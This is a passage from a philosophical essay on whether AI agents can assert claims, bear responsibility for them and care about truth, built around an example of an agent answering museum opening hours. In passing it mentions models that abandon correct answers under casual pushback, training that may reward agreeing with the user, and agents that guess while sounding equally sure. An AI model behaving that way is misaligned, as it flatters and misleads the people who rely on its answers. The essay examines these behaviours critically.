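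Making a claim can also commit a speaker to act. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't yet know what the sentence commits her to, so she can't really mean it.

The agent does more than the parrot. After it says that the museum is closed on Mondays, it can infer that Anna can't see the exhibition that day, and it can cite the page when she asks what entitles it to the claim. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT could already state many such connections between claims, but say that it couldn't stop when a light turned red. This was a reasonable point about a chatbot, but it has little force against machines in general, because an agent can decline to book the Monday ticket and a driverless car does stop at red lights.

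Another objection is that a model doesn't keep track of commitments. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, point out that its parameters don't change during a conversation. One reply is that the text of the conversation serves as a record, but they answer that adding to the text doesn't adjust the model's other concepts as learning something new should. The reply seems good enough for opening hours, since Anna doesn't revise her concept of a museum either when she learns that one is closed. The objection has more force over time. Unless the agent saves a note, it will start from the same mistaken yes when the next visitor asks, so it may have no way to keep a promise to Anna to be more careful in future.

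### Who takes responsibility for the answer

Sparrow and Flenady build a general argument on Brandom's account, in which to assert something is to do something one is responsible for. Most people who have considered the question agree that machines can't be responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything, and that their outputs justify a belief only when some person vouches for them. They call the lack of a responsible speaker the "testimony gap", and think we rarely notice it because a manufacturer, regulator or employer has usually vouched for the machine already.

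They argue that machines can't be responsible because remorse and punishment make sense only for beings whose faces and bodies can express feeling. They know this is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying responsibility to machines would work just as well.

A person who vouches for a machine has to do more than repeat its output. If a doctor defends a diagnosis by saying "the machine said so", Sparrow and Flenady suggest McDowell would count this as an excuse, not a justification. The doctor would need to give grounds for relying on the machine, such as a record of its results that other doctors could examine. Even then, her justification would never be final, because her colleagues might later decide she had been wrong to trust the machine.

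In the museum example, the staff vouch for what the page lists, and Anna can rely on them when the agent passes this on correctly. They don't vouch for the agent's reading of the page. If it mistook the winter hours for the summer ones, the agent, or the company that offers it, would be responsible for the mistake. Courts have begun to deal with such cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

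Burge's view gives a similar result. In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), he says that our entitlement to accept what people tell us doesn't cover a clock, because a clock asserts nothing. Someone who trusts a clock needs other grounds. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later extended this work to computer-aided mathematical proofs.

Sparrow and Flenady's claim that a machine's outputs in themselves provide no reason for belief is too strong if it covers evidence of every kind. They allow that a person who has watched a machine for long enough may form beliefs based on what it produces, but they deny that it can make a claim that others can take over on its authority. Even for its outputs to be evidence to someone who has watched it, the agent needs to be reliable in the right way. Christopher Peacocke describes a woman who sometimes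 finds out whether it is raining by looking and sometimes works it out from astrology. Her friend can't learn that it is raining by taking her word for it, even on days when she has looked. Anna is in the friend's position if the agent sometimes reads the page and sometimes guesses, and sounds equally sure either way.

Their argument also depends on moving from moral responsibility to responsibility for one's beliefs. A person incapable of remorse could still know that the museum is closed, and why. Brandom would say that he is responsible for his beliefs as long as other people treat him as committed to what he says. If so, the agent's case depends on whether we can treat it that way, which is less clearly impossible than punishing it.

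Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that we already treat chatbots as responsible for what they say. When a chatbot gives the wrong starting time for a film, the user complains to the chatbot, and the chatbot apologizes. Löhr points out that a speaker's obligations are to particular people. If Anna finds the museum locked, she is owed an explanation, and in the conversation the agent seems to owe it. So either the agent isn't really speaking, in which case we have no good words for what it does, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility. Löhr prefers the second option. But we can also describe someone in a game or a play as owing an apology, so the way users talk to chatbots doesn't settle what the chatbots owe.

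Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, takes the first option. He says that language models conform to the patterns of reasoning without following its norms, and that they only simulate assertion. He argues mainly that training teaches a model statistical regularities, even when people correct it. This argument is weak on its own, since children also begin by conforming to patterns. He argues more convincingly that fluent output alone can't show that a speaker has taken on a commitment.

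*There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) also starts from Brandom but reaches the opposite conclusion to Sambrotta's. Brandom compares reasoning together to a game in which players ask each other for reasons and give them. According to Marchettoni, any AI system that can play this game has a place in the space of reasons, however complex its network. This condition seems right as long as playing means more than producing the usual moves. A player has to treat a reason, such as "I went in last Monday", differently from a bare "you're wrong", and in the 2025 experiments the models did this only some of the time. This suggests that they played badly, and perhaps that they weren't fully playing, but it doesn't support Sambrotta's view that they couldn't play at all.

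### Caring whether one is right

The philosopher John Haugeland thought machines lacked something more basic. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes his remark that "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". For Haugeland, understanding a claim involves holding oneself to getting it right, and someone who does this can't simply accept conflicting evidence. Suppose the museum's page lists it as closed on Mondays, but the booking system is selling Monday tickets. A person who cares whether the museum is open will check the date, look for a special event or ring the front desk. If nothing resolves the conflict, she will tell Anna that she doesn't know.

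Almotahari argues that a cooperative speaker shows the listener a kind of respect, because the speaker is disposed to take her goals into account and get things right for her. Within a shared project, anyone shown this respect owes it in return, and accepting it without returning it is taking advantage. We don't owe this respect to present language models, so they can't be showing it to us and aren't cooperative speakers. Since assertion at its best depends on cooperation, Almotahari concludes that they can't assert anything.

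A defender of chatbots can reply that airport passengers learn a flight is late in the same way whether an employee or a computer announces it over the loudspeaker. Almotahari answers that these are different ways of passing on knowledge, because only the employee gives her word. But he infers what models are like from what we owe them. Someone unsure whether a model has the relevant kind of respect will be equally unsure whether we owe it any, so his argument is unlikely to persuade them.

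Haugeland's requirement is also too strong if it applies to every claim. A bored clerk at a tourist office may not care whether he is right about the museum, but he still understands what he tells Anna. Haugeland could reply that the clerk cares about being right in the rest of his life, when he needs to catch a train or collect his wages, and that this is how he came to understand such sentences. The agent has no other life in which it needs to be right. Ratings of its answers may have trained it to check pages, but they may also have trained it to agree with Anna.

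"Caring" can be defined by behaviour alone. An agent would then care whether the museum was open if it kept checking when its sources conflicted, kept its answer when Anna merely insisted, and gave it up when she sent a newer notice. Engineers could build and test such an agent, and it would be much easier to describe as responding to reasons than the models that gave way to casual pushback. Haugeland would probably say that it still had nothing at stake, since Anna is the one who would make a wasted trip if the answer were wrong.
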